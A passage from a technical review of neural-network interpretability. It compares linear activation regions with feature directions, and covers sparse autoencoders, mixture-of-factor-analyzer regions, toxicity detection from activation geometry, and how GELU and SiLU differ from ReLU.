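### Detecting toxic text

Balestriero, Cosentino and Shekkizhar (2023), in *Characterizing Large Language Model Geometry Helps Solve Toxicity Detection and Generation*, applied similar ideas to the language models Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B. Both have gated MLPs, in which an activated projection of the input, the gate, multiplies a second projection. For each token, they computed two quantities from the gate's preactivations:

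- the share of units whose preactivation is positive
- the distance to the nearest hyperplane where a unit changes sign

They summarised the first by its average, minimum, maximum and spread over the tokens of a text, and the second by its average, minimum and spread. This gives seven numbers per layer, or 224 for a model with 32 layers.

A linear classifier trained on the 224 numbers from Llama2-7B separated toxic from non-toxic text with an AUC of 0.992. The best of six publicly available toxicity classifiers reached 0.821. Using only the first three layers gave an AUC of 0.947 and took about five milliseconds per text.

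Part of this success probably comes from recognising a text's source. The toxic examples were offensive Wikipedia comments from the Jigsaw data set and documents from a general text collection with a toxic sentence inserted at a random place. According to the paper's appendix, the toxicity evaluations left out the inoffensive Wikipedia comments, although the main text lists them among the non-toxic examples. A classifier could then label every Wikipedia comment toxic and be right. The same 224 numbers are very good at identifying sources, with an AUC of around 0.99 for most of the seven sources in a separate test. When Balestriero and colleagues included the inoffensive comments, the AUC for toxicity fell to 0.898 for Llama2-7B and 0.881 for Mistral-7B.

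It is similarly unclear whether the inserted sentences are detected because they are toxic or because they are out of place. A toxic sentence in the middle of a patent or a piece of code is both, and the minimum and maximum over tokens are well suited to picking up a few odd tokens. Inserting harmless sentences into the other documents would separate the two effects.

Using gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, Balestriero and colleagues also report an AUC of 0.9988 on the official Jigsaw test, above the 0.9885 of the competition's leading entry. An AUC of 0.9988 is surprisingly high for human labels, especially since they found plainly wrong labels in the training data.

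Even a perfect score wouldn't show that the regions have meanings, because the share of positive units measures how many units are on but not which ones. Two tokens could turn on opposite halves of a layer and receive the same number, so the method discards nearly all the information that identifies a region. Balestriero and colleagues accept that their summary is very coarse and expect it to suit coarse tasks.

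Balestriero and colleagues trained their own classifier on examples from this data but compared it with six ready-made models. They left out the most important comparison, which is with a linear classifier trained on the ordinary activations of Llama2-7B or Mistral-7B, the usual way to find out what a layer represents. A fair test should use the same texts and layers, and should also reduce the activations to 224 numbers. Without this test, we can't know whether signs and distances to hyperplanes add anything to the activations they come from.

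### Switching units and features in language models

More recent work on language models tends to examine which individual units or features are active rather than whole activation patterns. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025) selects units by how their activity is distributed across programming languages. Removing 14,304 units that were active regardless of language, about 1% of the total, reduced the code generation score to zero. Researchers can therefore use activity statistics to find units that a model needs, without analyzing linear regions.

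In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) studied switching among learned features. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that expresses a model's activation as a sum of a few learned directions, or features, chosen from many thousands. It scores every feature and keeps only some of them. A TopK autoencoder keeps a fixed number of features with the highest positive scores, while a ReLU autoencoder keeps all features with positive scores. The set of features it keeps is a kind of activation pattern.

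Li set one feature to zero in small Pythia language models and checked whether the set of active features in the next layer changed.

| Type | Cases in which the set changed | Share of the total change due to features that switched |
|---|---|---|
| TopK (five pairs of layers) | 74–89% | 73–84% |
| ReLU (one pair) | 69% | 5% |

The total change is the squared change in the strengths of all features. For TopK, the last column covers only the cases in which the set changed. The two types differ because a TopK feature jumps from zero to a substantial value when it enters the set, while a ReLU feature grows gradually from zero.

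Many units in a ReLU network can switch on or off while the activations barely change, because a unit close to its threshold contributes almost nothing on either side of it. The Hamming distance between activation patterns counts these switches as much as any others. A unit's slope changes abruptly when it switches, so the distance may still be informative about affine maps, but it can be a poor guide to how much the network's activations have changed.

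Li then tested whether keeping track of the switches improves explanations. The usual method predicts an intervention's effect by assuming that the same features stay active. Li's method recalculates which features are active, and for one pair of layers in Pythia-70M this reduced the median error in the predicted feature strengths from 0.739 to 0.121, where 1 is the error from predicting no change. But its predictions were worse than the usual method's for estimating how the model's preference between singular and plural verbs would change. The features that switched on or off implied a larger change in the model's activations than occurred.

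## Regions or directions as the unit of explanation

Regions describe a ReLU network exactly, while directions only approximate it. But an explanation has to be short enough to use, and directions give much shorter ones. Black and colleagues presented regions as a modification of the directions view and suggested that a good account of superposition might need both.

### The case for regions

If a feature is a direction, strengthening it should increase its effect and change nothing else. In a nonlinear network this holds only over a limited range, and the directions view gives no way to find that range. A direction's effect also depends on what else is active. In the seven-region network with x1 at 0.5, a small increase in x1 raises the output if x2 is 0.2 and lowers it by the same amount if x2 is 0.8, because the two inputs lie on opposite sides of the border of h3.

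Superposition depends on the borders between linear regions. Black and colleagues imagine a unit A that responds to cat ears, car wheels and clock faces, and a unit B that responds to dog noses, dumbbells and car wheels. If A and B output either 0 or 1, a later unit can detect car wheels by computing ReLU(A + B − 1). A cat ear turns on only A, so the threshold keeps the later unit off. A clock face next to a dumbbell would still turn it on, so this works only if such pairs are rare.

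Interference can also hide a feature that is present. Suppose three features have directions in a plane, given by vectors of length 1 at 120 degrees to one another, and each feature has a unit that applies ReLU to the inner product of the activation with its direction. If only feature 2 is present, with strength 0.4, its unit outputs 0.4 and the other two units are off. Adding feature 1 with strength 1 changes the preactivation of unit 2 to 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, so unit 2 turns off, although the direction and strength of feature 2 have not changed.

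Black and colleagues argue that even a complete list of feature directions would not explain a network, because for most combinations of features one would still have to calculate the interference to know which units are on. They acknowledge that directions could be enough if interference is negligible for inputs that occur in practice.

### The case for directions

Ten independent features that are each either present or absent need ten directions, but they form 1,024 combinations, each of which may have its own region. Twenty features form more than a million combinations. Someone who describes a network region by region has to study each combination separately, whereas the description of a direction applies to every combination that includes its feature. Olah (2023) argues in *Distributed Representations* that researchers have to decompose representations into independent components to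 escape the curse of dimensionality, in which the number of cases grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

A region's affine map also doesn't show what the region has in common with others. A reader of the polytope post asked how regions would help someone find what photos of sunny days have in common and then apply it to a photo of a duck. If a direction represents sunny days, one could add it to the duck photo's activation. To do this with regions, one could look for units that are in the same state for all the sunny photos, but if those units are polysemantic, the photos could share those states without sharing a feature.

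Clustering has the same limitation. Black and colleagues point out that sorting activations into N clusters is like using N features, only one of which can be active at a time. A duck on a sunny day then needs its own cluster, unrelated to the clusters for ducks and for sunny days.

### Nanda's objections

In the comments on Black and colleagues' LessWrong post, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda raised several objections, including one about normalization. A transformer rescales the residual stream's vector to a roughly fixed length before each block reads it. This preserves the vector's direction but can move it into a different region. The scaling factor depends on every feature present, so it is hard to control. For example, a vector with 1 along one feature's direction and 0 elsewhere has length 1. If a second feature adds 3 in a perpendicular direction, rescaling the result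 to length 1 reduces the first entry to about 0.32, which would turn off a unit with a threshold of 0.5 on that entry. Nanda suggested that normalization should therefore favour meaningful directions over meaningful polytopes.

Sharkey, replying for the authors, found this reasonable and said they had not thought much about normalization. But a network could have both meaningful directions and meaningful polytopes. If every boundary passes through the origin, rescaling a vector never moves it across one, and Sharkey argued that polytopes are then essentially directions. This is true only of very narrow polytopes. For example, both borders of the quadrant where h1 and h2 are on pass through the origin, but the quadrant contains (1, 0.1) and (0.1, 1), which point in very different directions.

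Sharkey added that the polytope lens matters only for what a perfectly linear model can't explain. Nanda replied that the directions view never assumed linearity between layers. Researchers interpret the directions before and after a nonlinear step, then work out how the step turns the earlier directions into the later ones, as Nanda did when analyzing a network that performs modular addition. The view even requires nonlinear steps, since a linear map can only recombine the directions it receives.

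Nanda also pointed out that every ReLU network has polytopes, even one with random weights, so their existence is no evidence that they are useful for interpretation. Supporting the polytope lens requires showing that polytopes describe what a trained network is doing better than directions do.

In reply to the question about the duck, Sharkey conceded that descriptions by region do not yet decompose into simpler features, and called this one of the major problems to solve before polytopes can be really useful in explanations. A cluster may have one meaning at one level of description and still combine several simpler features. Sharkey proposed looking for directions among activation patterns instead of activations. Each direction would represent a pathway through several layers, and if no two pathways shared a unit, the network could be understood by adding the pathways up. But Sharkey strongly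 expected pathways to interact and had no solution for that case.

### Sparse autoencoders use both

A sparse autoencoder offers a way to combine directions and regions. It takes an activation x from a model and computes

z = ρ(W_enc·x + b_enc), then x̂ = W_dec·z + b_dec

where x̂ is an approximation of x. The entries of z are the latents. Each latent has its own direction, a column of W_dec, and the function ρ sets most latents to zero. Besides the ReLU and TopK versions that Li studied, there is JumpReLU, which keeps the latents whose preactivations exceed a chosen threshold. In TopK, K is the number of latents kept.

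Budd, Ideami and colleagues (2025), in *SplInterp*, analysed these autoencoders with spline theory. As in a ReLU layer, a diagonal matrix P with a 1 for each active latent can replace ρ:

x̂ = W_dec·P·(W_enc·x + b_enc) + b_dec

All inputs with the same set of active latents form a convex region and share one affine map. With ReLU, the maps of neighboring regions agree at their shared border, but with JumpReLU and TopK the output can jump there.

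A latent is active across many regions. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) describes its receptive field, the set of inputs that activate it, as the union of those regions. For ReLU and JumpReLU, this union is a half-space. For TopK, the union also depends on the preactivations of the other latents. For example, if K is 1 and two latents have preactivations (x1, x2), the first is active at (1, 0.5) but not at (1, 2), although x1 is the same.

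The regions of a TopK autoencoder form a power diagram. Each latent's encoder vector is a centre, with a weight given by the same formula as for a max-affine spline. An input activates the K latents whose centres are nearest by the weighted distance. Budd and colleagues show that this diagram is equivalent to an ordinary power diagram in which each region's centre is the average of the encoder vectors of its K active latents.

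The regions therefore can't be chosen independently. With K = 2, four latents form six pairs, and each pair has an average. The four latents can be split into two pairs in three ways, and the midpoint between the two pairs' averages must be the same for all three. Most sets of six points fail this condition. The corners of a regular hexagon satisfy it, because they are the pairwise averages of the vectors (1, √3), (1, −√3), (0, 0) and (−2, 0), so Budd and colleagues are mistaken in giving them as an example of points that can't be pairwise averages.

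### What shared directions cost

Budd and colleagues place the sparse autoencoder between two simpler methods, k-means and k-means with a local correction. K-means replaces each data point with the average of its cluster, so its output is constant on each region. The correction adds to this average the variation along the directions in which the region's data vary most, which principal component analysis (PCA) finds. This gives the most accurate map of a given rank on that region. When they trained TopK autoencoders on 100 points in the plane, drawn from three clusters, the autoencoders had lower error than k-means but higher error than k-means with the correction.

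The local method is more accurate because each region has its own directions. But the first coordinate in one region has no relation to the first coordinate in another, so a researcher has to interpret each region from scratch. A sparse autoencoder reuses its directions across regions. With ten latents and K = 2, it has up to 45 regions but only ten directions to interpret, while a separate pair for each region would make 90. Budd and colleagues describe this sharing as giving up accuracy for interpretability, but their theorem covers only the accuracy. Sharing directions makes a short description possible, but it doesn't guarantee that they mean anything.

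The encoder determines the regions, and the decoder determines the output on them. Budd and colleagues used this division to train the two parts in turn, with gradient descent for the encoder and an exact least-squares solution for the decoder. With ReLU, this method gave lower test errors than ordinary training on MNIST and on activations from the language model Gemma-2-2B, especially when data were scarce. With TopK on Gemma-2-2B, the method was unstable for small K and did worse than ordinary training even for K = 320 and K = 640.

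### Concepts that follow a curve

Some concepts fit neither a single direction nor a single region. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) found that activations for the days of the week form a loop in Llama-3.1-8B, while those for colours form a curved surface. When the researchers moved an activation step by step from the centre of the "Wednesday" examples to that of the "Thursday" examples, the model's output probabilities changed smoothly.

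A sparse autoencoder can represent a loop in two ways. A small group of latents can span the plane that contains the loop, with the same latents active all the way round, or many latents can tile it, with each active on only a short stretch. In tests on artificial data with known shapes, Bhalla and colleagues found that an autoencoder with 512 latents recovered the shapes best when about four were active at a time. With fewer active, each shape was split across unrelated groups of latents, and with more, many redundant latents responded to each point. In practice, autoencoders tended to mix the two solutions.

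This could explain why changing a single latent often has little effect or makes a model incoherent, since the change can push the activation off the curve. Goodfire's *The world inside neural networks* gives an example from the mountain car task. Moving an activation in a straight line from one car position to another garbled the output along the way, and on some lines the car jumped to an unrelated position.

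These results count against using one direction for every concept, but they don't support using a network's activation regions instead. Describing a loop in a plane still takes only two directions and a rule for how they vary together. Bhalla and colleagues recommend looking for groups of latents that form a shape, and developed a method that finds such groups from how often latents are active together.

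### Regions fitted to activations

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, made regions the starting point. They used a mixture of factor analyzers (MFA), a statistical model that covers the data with many Gaussian distributions. Gaussian number k has a centre μ_k and a matrix W_k whose few columns span the directions in which its data mostly vary. The model treats an activation as

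x = μ_k + W_k·z + noise

where z is a short vector of coordinates drawn from a standard normal distribution. The noise is independent in each dimension, so the covariance of the Gaussian is W_k·W_kᵀ + Ψ, where Ψ is a diagonal matrix of noise variances that all the Gaussians share.

To decompose an activation, the method first uses Bayes' theorem to calculate how likely each Gaussian is to have produced it. It then estimates z, which gives the activation's position relative to the centre. Rotating the columns of W_k doesn't change the covariance, so only the subspace as a whole is meaningful, not its individual axes.

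Shafran and colleagues fitted twelve of these models to residual-stream activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, taken at about one third and two thirds of each model's depth. Each fit used 100 million activations and 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 Gaussians, each with ten directions. They chose the starting centres with k-means, then adjusted all the parameters by gradient descent to maximise the likelihood of the data.

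Some Gaussians were narrow, such as one for the word "National" in different contexts, and others covered a broad theme, such as film genres. Moving an activation towards the centre of the film Gaussian promoted words like "thriller" and "sitcom", while moving it along one of that Gaussian's axes promoted "detective" and "spy". Gemma's Gaussians were mostly narrow when there were many of them, but Llama's stayed mostly broad even when there were 32,000. Larger concepts, such as emotions, spanned several neighbouring Gaussians. Among 670 Gaussians, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours, and 20% with all three, according to a language model's judgements of the examples.

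These regions differ from the ones that the network's own units create. They depend only on where activations lie, so changing the weights of every later layer would leave them the same. Their borders are also generally curved, because each Gaussian has its own covariance. In the seven-region network, a cluster of inputs around (0.5, 0.5) could get a single Gaussian even though the slope reverses inside it, and two clusters inside the triangle could get two Gaussians even though the network applies the same affine map to both. Success with fitted regions is therefore evidence that activations have local structure, not that activation regions are good units of explanation.

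### How fitted regions compare with sparse autoencoders

An MFA is close to the local method that Budd and colleagues describe, in which each region has its own centre and directions. It needs many vectors. An MFA with 32,000 Gaussians has 352,000 centres and directions in total, while the autoencoders that Shafran and colleagues used for Gemma have about 65,000 latents. The table shows the mean squared error on Wikipedia text for the largest models.

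| Model and layer | Sparse autoencoder | MFA | K-means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 6 | 0.592 | 0.800 | 1.104 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 18 | 4.595 | 4.477 | 5.966 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 8 | 0.023 | 0.004 | 0.005 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 22 | 0.038 | 0.045 | 0.066 |

Shafran and colleagues write that the autoencoders had lower errors in all settings, but their figures show this for only two of the four layers. At layer 8 of Llama, even k-means did better than the autoencoder, so that autoencoder is a weak baseline. An autoencoder can use a different combination of latents for every input, whereas an MFA has only ten directions around each centre. An MFA can also fail on unfamiliar inputs, because it assigns them to the best available Gaussian even when none fits well.

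To compare interpretability, Shafran and colleagues split 50 activations per method into parts and measured what share of the total length came from interpretable parts. The average share was 0.96 for MFA and 0.29 for the autoencoders, but the test of interpretability differed between them. An autoencoder's latent counted as interpretable if a published description of it matched the context. For the position within a Gaussian, people judged whether the activation's nearest neighbours shared something that distant examples lacked. MFA also has only two parts to judge, the centre and the offset, and labelling the centre correctly can account for much of the total.

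They also tested whether each method could find the part of an activation that carries particular information, which is a place's continent, country or language in RAVEL and the position of the right answer to a multiple-choice question in MCQA. A method scores well if changing only the part it finds changes the model's answer as intended. DBM and DAS are supervised methods, which learn from examples of the desired change. DBM selects entries of the activation, and DAS learns new directions.

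| Task | Model | MFA | Sparse autoencoder | PCA | DAS | DBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | Gemma-2-2B | 85.7 | 71.7 | 70.0 | 84.2 | 69.7 |
| Continent | Llama-3.1-8B | 81.6 | 70.6 | 74.0 | 81.1 | 78.1 |
| Country | Gemma-2-2B | 60.0 | 56.1 | 53.0 | 67.7 | 65.0 |
| Country | Llama-3.1-8B | 62.8 | 57.6 | 54.0 | 64.1 | 60.4 |
| Language | Gemma-2-2B | 64.0 | 58.9 | 56.0 | 69.7 | 58.0 |
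| Language | Llama-3.1-8B | 67.3 | 56.8 | 57.0 | 69.1 | 63.1 |
| MCQA | Gemma-2-2B | 80.2 | 64.9 | 77.9 | 92.0 | 82.1 |
| MCQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5 | 65.6 | 74.3 | 91.7 | 75.0 |

MFA beat the autoencoders on all eight tasks, but regions may not be the reason. Shafran and colleagues fitted new, much smaller MFAs to the benchmark's own training data, an advantage that general-purpose autoencoders lack. They also tried a single factor analyzer, which has one set of directions and no regions. It scored as well as the mixture on RAVEL but only about 35% on MCQA, and they take the MCQA result as support for local structure. However, PCA also uses one set of directions for all inputs, and it scored 77.9% and 74.3% on MCQA, so the single factor analyzer may have done poorly because it had too few directions.

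To steer the model, they moved activations towards a Gaussian's centre and had a language model rate the resulting text for fluency and for how well it expressed the intended concept. Compared with adding an autoencoder's direction, this roughly doubled the median score on Gemma and raised it by about a third on Llama, except at layer 8. Fluency was lower on Gemma, and prompting the model still worked better than any of the unsupervised methods. Adding the centre to the activation instead of moving towards it cut the average score in one test from 0.24 to 0.12, so the centre is more useful as a location than as a direction. But moving towards the centre also erases part of the original activation, up to 80% at the strongest setting, so some of the gain may come from replacing the context.

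### Evidence that would favour one unit

One useful test is to change two features separately, then together, and check whether their effects add. In the seven-region network, the output at (0.2, 0.2) is 0.4. Raising either input by 0.5 raises the output by 0.5, so adding the effects predicts 1.4 for raising both, but the actual output is 0.6. Directions would be enough to explain a trained network if the effects added for most pairs of features, whereas regions would be necessary if addition often failed and the borders and affine maps predicted the failures.

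Another test would check whether different ranges of strength along one polysemantic direction have different meanings. If they do, that would be strong evidence for polytopes. A reader of the polytope post distinguished this idea from the unsurprising claim that similar inputs have similar activations. Sharkey confirmed that the GPT-2 clusters came from whole activation vectors, so they bear only on the claim about similar inputs. The test would require examples from the full range of strengths, and a comparison between the points where the meaning changes and the points where units switch.

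A good test of directions as the unit of explanation would be whether descriptions of individual features can be used to predict what the network does when several features occur together in a new combination. A researcher could base each description on inputs where that feature appears without the others. With a list of regions, the researcher could not predict what the network does in a region that no example has reached without also calculating that region's affine map.

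Either unit should also do better on a trained network than on a random one. Budd and colleagues cite an experiment by Heap and colleagues (2025) in which sparse autoencoders extracted features from transformers with random weights. These features scored about as well on automated interpretability tests as those from a trained transformer. Nanda objected that finding polytopes that look meaningful isn't enough to show that the network uses them, and the same objection therefore applies to learned directions.

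## What GELU and SiLU do to the regions

Exact linear regions require an activation function made of straight pieces, but most language models use smooth functions in their MLPs. The two most common are GELU (Gaussian error linear unit) and SiLU (sigmoid linear unit):

GELU(z) = z·Φ(z)
SiLU(z) = z·σ(z), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a random number from the standard normal distribution is below z. Both Φ and σ rise smoothly from 0 to 1 and equal 1/2 at z = 0. ReLU also multiplies z by a factor, but its factor jumps from 0 to 1 at z = 0. GPT-2 uses GELU, and Llama models use SiLU inside a gated MLP called SwiGLU.

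In *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) derived GELU from a random switch that outputs its input z with probability Φ(z) and 0 otherwise. The switch's average output is z·Φ(z), which is GELU. They chose Φ, the standard normal cumulative distribution function, because preactivations tend to be normally distributed, especially with batch normalization. They also trained competitive networks with the random switch as the only nonlinearity.

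### Why no linear region survives

The slope of GELU is Φ(z) + z·φ(z), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function and φ is its density. This slope changes continuously and is not constant on any interval. The same is true of SiLU.

An MLP with GELU or SiLU activations either computes a single affine map on its whole input space or has no linear region at all. Both activations are analytic, meaning that a power series describes them near every point. Sums and compositions of analytic functions are analytic, so the whole network is too, and an analytic function that is affine on some nonempty open set is affine everywhere. The first case can occur through exact cancellation, since GELU(x) − GELU(−x) = x, and the same identity holds for ReLU.

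Replacing ReLU with GELU in the seven-region network turns its ridge into a rounded hump. The highest output is still 1 and still occurs where h1 + h2 = 1, but on the diagonal this point moves from (0.5, 0.5) to about (0.67, 0.67). At (0.8, 0.8), the output rises from 0.4 to 0.95.

One can still call a unit "on" when its preactivation is positive and group inputs by which units are on. These regions have curved borders and may not be convex. In the GELU version of the network, all three preactivations are positive at (1.2, 0.1) and (0.1, 1.2). At their midpoint, (0.65, 0.65), h1 + h2 is only 0.96, so the preactivation of h3 is negative and the midpoint is in a different region.

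### Soft codes

A ReLU unit outputs t·z, where t is its entry in the activation pattern. *From Hard to Soft* (Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2018) extended spline theory to smooth functions by replacing the unit's hard choice between the pieces 0 and z with a probability.

Now imagine that the unit's input x came from one of two Gaussian clouds of equal width, centred on the two centres of the unit's power diagram, 0 and w. The power diagram gives x to the centre with the smallest squared distance minus weight. Balestriero and Baraniuk choose the clouds' prior probabilities so that the probability of each cloud, given x, is proportional to

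exp(−½·(squared distance − weight))

Completing the square, as in the derivation of the power diagram, turns this into e raised to the value of the piece, times a factor that both clouds share. The odds of "on" against "off" are therefore e^z to 1, and the probability of "on" is e^z / (1 + e^z) = σ(z). Using this probability as t gives the output z·σ(z), which is SiLU.

For the input (2, −1), the first layer of the seven-region network has the hard code (1, 0). Its soft code is (0.88, 0.27), so the layer outputs 1.76 and −0.27 with SiLU, compared with 2 and 0 with ReLU. The inputs (2, −1) and (200, −100) have the same hard code but different soft codes, because the soft code also depends on how far each preactivation is from zero.

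A more general version has a setting β between 0 and 1. It chooses t to maximise

β·t·z + (1 − β)·H(t)

where H(t) = −t·log t − (1 − t)·log(1 − t) is the entropy, which is largest at t = 1/2. The first term favours a firm choice of the larger piece and the second favours indecision. Setting the derivative to zero gives t = σ(ηz), with η = β/(1 − β), and the output z·σ(ηz), known as swish. With β = 1/2, η is 1 and the function is SiLU. As β approaches 1, η grows without limit and the function approaches ReLU. As β approaches 0, t approaches 1/2 for every input, and the unit becomes linear. GELU is not exactly in this family, but Hendrycks and Gimpel approximate it by z·σ(1.702z), which is off by at most about 0.02. That corresponds to a β of about 0.63.

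The probabilities are a modelling device. A trained network is deterministic, and its inputs don't come from two clouds per unit, so an entry of 0.88 isn't the frequency of any event. Balestriero and Baraniuk's theorem also requires a layer's weight vectors to be orthogonal for its units to be treated as independent in this model. The 3,072 weight vectors in an MLP layer of the smallest GPT-2 can't all be orthogonal, because they have only 768 dimensions.

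### Gate and slope

A unit's gate is the factor that multiplies z, which is Φ(z) for GELU and σ(z) for SiLU. Except at z = 0, the gate equals the output divided by the input. For ReLU, the gate is also the slope, so a single diagonal matrix D gives both the network's output and its response to small changes. For smooth functions such as GELU and SiLU, the gate and the slope differ.

| z | GELU gate | GELU slope | SiLU gate | SiLU slope |
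|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.023 | −0.085 | 0.119 | −0.091 |
| −1 | 0.159 | −0.083 | 0.269 | 0.072 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.841 | 1.083 | 0.731 | 0.928 |
| 2 | 0.977 | 1.085 | 0.881 | 1.091 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 1.012 | 0.953 | 1.088 |

Each column gives a different linear description of the network. Filling D with gates and multiplying out the layers reproduces the output exactly at the chosen input, but gives the wrong response to changes in that input. Filling D with slopes gives the Jacobian, which correctly describes the response to small changes but needs a separately computed constant to reproduce the output. For example, raising z from 1 to 1.1 raises GELU by 0.109. Multiplying the change in z by the slope gives 0.108, while multiplying it by the gate gives 0.084. At z = −1, raising z lowers GELU, so the slope is negative, but the gate is still positive.

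Black and colleagues suggest handling GELU by averaging the affine maps of all the pieces, weighted by the soft code. This averaged map is the gate description, so unlike the map of a ReLU region, it can't be used to predict what happens to nearby inputs.

*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) applied the gate description to entire language models, including Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3. The method freezes the nonlinear factors in the activation functions, normalization and attention at their values for one input, then computes the Jacobian of what remains. Multiplying the resulting matrices by the input reproduced the output with a relative error of about 10⁻⁶. The ordinary Jacobian did not reach this accuracy.

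The name "locally linear" is misleading because the match holds at a single input and, as Golden says, not in its neighbourhood. The exact match is also weak evidence for this particular matrix, because for any nonzero input and any output, many matrices map the input to the output. The case for this one therefore depends on what it reveals. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", its main output directions corresponded to likely next words such as "most", and its main input directions to words in the prompt.

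### How far from ReLU?

GELU and SiLU lie below ReLU everywhere except at z = 0, where all three are zero. The gap is |z|·Φ(−|z|) for GELU and |z|·σ(−|z|) for SiLU, so it is the same for z and −z. GELU's gap peaks at 0.17, where |z| is about 0.75, and falls below 0.01 once |z| exceeds 2.7. SiLU's gap peaks at 0.28, where |z| is about 1.28, and doesn't fall below 0.01 until |z| reaches about 6.5.

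The region picture is therefore a good approximation only for units whose preactivations are mostly far from zero. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) calculates a root-mean-square gap of about 0.127 between GELU and ReLU when preactivations follow a standard normal distribution. The same calculation for SiLU gives about 0.21. ReLU's output has a root-mean-square size of 0.71, so the gaps are 18% and 30% of that.

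These numbers depend on the scale of the weights, which is arbitrary for a ReLU unit but determines how sharply a GELU unit switches. Multiplying a GELU unit's input weights and bias by 10 and dividing its output weights by 10 replaces z·Φ(z) with z·Φ(10z), which is within 0.017 of ReLU everywhere.

Measurements of real preactivations are incomplete. *Accelerating Large Language Models through Partially Linear Feed-Forward Network* (2025) found that, on average, 65% of a unit's preactivations fall within 18 to 20% of their total range in three models with GELU and in LLaMA2-7B, which uses SiLU. The middle 65% of a million draws from a normal distribution would also cover about 19% of their range, so this figure alone doesn't support the paper's description of the distribution as highly skewed and power-law-like. The figure also doesn't show whether the crowded part of the range lies near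 zero, and the gap depends on that.

*Sliding Networks* (2026) measured the shape of the distribution of values across the 3,072 units of each MLP in a transformer with GELU. Excess kurtosis measures how heavy a distribution's tails are, and is 0 for a normal distribution. After 4,500 training updates, the excess kurtosis was between 29 and 79 in the first block, but the median over all blocks was only about 0.5. Hendrycks and Gimpel's assumption of normality is therefore reasonable for some layers and badly wrong for others. *Sliding Networks* standardised each set of values before measuring its shape, so the result doesn't show where the values lie relative to zero.

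Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2023) provide more direct evidence in *ReLU Strikes Back*. They replaced GELU with ReLU in Falcon 7B and SiLU with ReLU in Llama 7B, then trained the models further. Afterwards, 94% of the ReLU outputs in Falcon and 62% of those in Llama were zero. The distribution of preactivations hardly changed during this training, so most preactivations must have been negative in the original models too.

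GELU and SiLU don't set negative preactivations to zero, so these values can still carry information, even though a pattern of signs records them all as "off". *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) studies Pythia, Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. In units whose preactivations are far from normally distributed, it links negative values to syntax.

### Approximation by straight pieces

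Regions reappear if we approximate the smooth function with straight segments. Suppose we join points on the graph of GELU at z = −4, −3.5, …, 4, and use 0 below this range and z above it. The 17 points give 18 linear pieces, and the error is at most about 0.025. Seventeen ReLU units can approximate one GELU unit this way, and the unit's one hyperplane becomes 17 parallel ones.

The number of regions then depends mainly on the accuracy we ask for. The first layer of the seven-region network has four regions with ReLU. With two GELU units, each approximated by 18 pieces, it has 18² = 324. Halving the spacing reduces the error to about 0.006 and raises the number of regions to 1,156. Aytekin treats a smooth activation as having infinitely many pieces, which makes the equivalent decision tree infinitely wide even for a single unit, but concedes that this may not be useful and suggests quantized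 activations with only a few pieces.

Ma and Wolfinger (2026), in *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*, extend linear regions to models with GELU and SwiGLU by replacing each smooth activation function with a small ReLU network that approximates it. By the universal approximation theorem, there are ReLU networks that keep the change in the whole model's output below any chosen ε on a given data set. Ma and Wolfinger call the resulting regions ε-effective. They consider it reasonable to require this accuracy only on a data set because natural language occupies only a small part of the input space.

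The proposition guarantees that such a replacement exists, but many replacements satisfy the same bound, and each has its own regions, so the regions belong to the replacement rather than to the original model. A bound on the output doesn't limit the error in the slopes. A zigzag of height 0.01 that repeats every 0.001 changes a function by at most 0.01, yet its slope alternates between 20 and −20. Two replacements can therefore both be accurate to within ε and have completely different affine maps. If the data set is finite, the bound doesn't apply to inputs between the data points.

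Ma and Wolfinger add that the replacement preserves the model's classification of every example. This holds if ε is small enough, because two scores that differ by less than 2ε can switch order when each can change by up to ε.

Evenly spaced segments avoid the problem with slopes. With a spacing of 0.5, each segment's slope is within about 0.2 of GELU's slope, and with a spacing of 0.1 it is within 0.04. The slope error shrinks in proportion to the spacing, while the output error shrinks with the square of the spacing, so an approximation that is good enough for predictions may be too coarse for reading off affine maps. Anyone who reports regions for a GELU model should state the approximation used and check that the conclusions still hold with a finer one.

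### Models trained with ReLU or converted to it

If ReLU models performed as well as smooth ones, researchers could study them instead and have exact regions. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's experiments, GELU had a slightly lower median error than ReLU, at 7.89% against 8.16% on CIFAR-10 and 20.74% against 21.77% on CIFAR-100.

Mirzadeh and colleagues trained language models with 1.3 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, comparing ReLU with z·σ(βz) for β set to 1 (SiLU), 1.7 (close to GELU) and 8. The models performed very similarly, and they say that slightly longer training with ReLU can close any small gap. The preactivations started out the same but gradually diverged, and became more concentrated around zero with ReLU. So we can't use measurements from a ReLU model to infer how close a GELU model's preactivations are to zero.

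Converting finished models slightly reduced their accuracy. After another 30 billion tokens of training, Falcon averaged 65.2% over nine tasks, down from 66.8%, and Llama averaged 67.1%, down from 68.4%. Falcon's loss was larger on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, where its accuracy fell from 74.5% to 69.2%. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the extra training may partly explain the gap.

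They also tried ReLU(z − 1) in Llama, which raises every unit's threshold and leaves about 95% of the units off. Accuracy was about the same as with ordinary ReLU. The model can evidently adapt to very different borders, so it is risky to infer from similar scores that a converted model has the same internal organisation as the original. Conversion gives Falcon's MLPs exact linear regions, but not Llama's, because Llama's gated MLPs also multiply two projections together.

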